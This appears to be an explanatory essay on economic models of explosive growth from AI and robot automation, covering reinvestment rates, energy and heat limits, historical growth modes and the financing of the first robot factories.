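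Here β is the weight of the physical tasks, and labour's growth includes any gains in workers' productivity. If β is a half and computing grows by 20% a year while labour doesn't grow, then output grows by 10% a year.

In Bara's numerical example, robots take over the physical tasks only after about 92 years, because these tasks need ten million times as much computation as the mental ones. That figure depends mostly on how fast he assumes computing power grows. If it grew 2.2-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI, robots would take over the physical tasks after about 23 years. Both his result and Binder's depend on which physical tasks stay difficult, and nobody has measured that for a whole economy.

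### Consumption, energy and heat

People who become richer may prefer to enjoy their wealth. Economists often estimate how much they would reinvest with a formula named after Frank Ramsey:

growth = (maximum growth − ρ) / θ

where ρ measures impatience and θ measures how strongly people prefer to consume similar amounts every year. With ρ at 10% and θ at 1.5, a maximum of 0.59 becomes 0.33, close to the growth rate behind the 2.2 years in Binder's last row. He argues that competition would push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year and only one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years.

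Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, ask how much saving it would take for world output to grow by 30% a year. In their model, a society that saves a share *s* of its output can do this if the capital cost of an AI worker is no more than

s<sup>10/7</sup> × $150,000

At the estimated cost of $15,000, a saving rate of 20% would be enough, and many countries already save that much. At $50,000, the necessary rate would be 46%. The calculation assumes that capital loses much less than 30% of its value a year, which is doubtful for AI chips because they lose about a fifth.

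Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to the idea that automation could cause explosive growth and found none decisive. Even so, they put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They took regulation seriously as an obstacle, but thought it would need lasting global cooperation to prevent such growth. They also complained that people who invoke physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

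The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Davidson and Hadshar's robots would use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or roughly 10,000 terawatts. That is about 500 times as much, or nine doublings, which would take about 11 years at 1.2 years each. But air and clouds stop almost half of the sunlight before it reaches the ground. Solar panels that turned a quarter of the rest into electricity could not supply 10,000 terawatts even if they covered all the land on Earth. Panels over an area the size of Canada would supply about 25 times the energy the world uses today, a level that would take five to six years to reach at the same pace. Unlike farms at a settlement's edge, these panels could go up in many places at once until good sites ran out.

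Nuclear power would need less land but would add heat. All the energy people use eventually becomes heat, and 1,000 terawatts spread over the Earth's surface is about two watts per square metre. That is nearly as much heat as is trapped by the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Using 10,000 terawatts would add ten times as much heat as using 1,000. Solar panels add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

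Raw materials seem to limit growth less than energy does, since mining is only about 1% of output and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is the exception. According to Binder, building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. If solar power with four hours of batteries replaced fossil fuels, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. Four hours of batteries wouldn't last through a winter night, so the actual increase would be larger.

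The growth rate of the energy supply is also limited. The fourth part of the series defines a system's energy payback time as the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it. For today's solar panels, this is about a year. If all their energy went into making new panels, their number could double every eight months.

The physical limits would therefore stop growth after roughly five to eight doublings, and could slow it sooner. They would still allow an economy dozens of times as large as today's.

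### Has growth sped up like this before?

The economist Robin Hanson has described history as a sequence of growth modes, each with a fairly steady doubling time. In round figures, the human economy doubled every 250,000 years when people hunted and gathered, every 1,000 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after industry spread. One explanation is that people learned each time to reproduce something that had been scarce. Farmers, unlike hunters, could increase their food supply by sowing part of their harvest and breeding their animals. Industrial economies could build more machines, which made them less dependent on land. On this view, AI and robots would make labour reproducible too.

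British data give the explanation some support. *Explosive growth from substitution* points out that rents hardly rose after 1750, even though population, wages and capital all grew quickly. Rents should have soared if the economy still depended on land as much as before. The obvious reason they didn't, according to the paper, is that coal and steam power replaced farmland and organic fuel.

Two transitions are very little evidence for a third. Doubling times fell by a factor of 250 in the first and about 70 in the second. Another fall within that range would bring them to between three weeks and three months. But if the factor keeps shrinking at the same rate, the next one is about 18 and the doubling time is ten months. The size of the second change also depends on how one measures it. Besiroglu said on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) that the Industrial Revolution increased growth perhaps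 tenfold. Figures for prehistoric output are mostly guesses based on population.

The cause of the Industrial Revolution is also uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu favour the explanation that larger populations had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. That loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children, and AI workers could restore it. Others think institutions mattered more. Even if a new input did cause the Industrial Revolution, the change took generations, and capital per worker in Britain barely rose before the 1830s.

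### Who pays for the first robots

At first, the existing economy has to supply almost everything the robot factories use. Suppose investors put a share *i* of GDP into them every year, and the factories reinvest all their own output and grow at a rate λ. They match the output of today's economy after

t = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λv/i)

With λ at 0.6 a year and v at 3, the result is close to the one in the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*:

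| Share of GDP invested each year | Years until robot factories match today's output |
|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 8.7 |
| 0.5% | 9.8 |
| 0.1% | 12.5 |

The amount in the first row is roughly what Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing, so it is close to the most that investors could redirect. Halving investment from 1% to 0.5% causes a delay of a little over a year, the time the robot factories take to double. The delay does not grow after that.

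The formula overestimates what small investments can achieve, because it assumes that the first dollar buys capital that can reproduce itself. A self-sufficient set of factories would need mines, steel mills and a chip plant, and an advanced chip plant alone might cost $20 billion. Until investors have paid for all of these, the robot factories must keep buying supplies from outside.

Binder also modelled the change with 71 industries, while keeping people's consumption at its present level or higher. Machine production doubles within months because it starts so small. Energy output takes longest to double because power stations need so much capital. With realistic saving and building times, it takes four to five years to double for the first time and about half as long to double again. Saving more than about 70% of output brings no further gain, because the makers of machines and metals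 can't expand any faster.

A shortage of finance can therefore delay the early period by years. Savers would have to pay for robots before anyone had shown that the robots could run a whole factory, while governments, home buyers and data centre developers competed for the same money. Machinery and building work would also become more expensive. If the robots worked, owners would soon have little need to borrow, because their investment would pay for itself in six weeks. They could expand out of profits, as the cotton manufacturers did, although competition would reduce those profits as robots multiplied.

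In the later period, the factories themselves produce the new capital. A company that owned the whole production chain could turn its steel into machines without needing anybody's savings. There would still never be enough capital to build everything at once, but the amount would double in a year or two. Longer delays would have to come from people choosing to consume more, governments restricting the factories, or a shortage of energy or land.

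Even then, AI's hardware might not grow faster than it did in 2026. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, or grow by about 52% a year. One that reinvested everything would grow by about 80% a year. The hyperscalers' spending was already rising by about 70% a year. If that continued, their spending would exhaust the world's savings by about 2033. Automated factories could let such growth continue beyond that date if they arrived in time.
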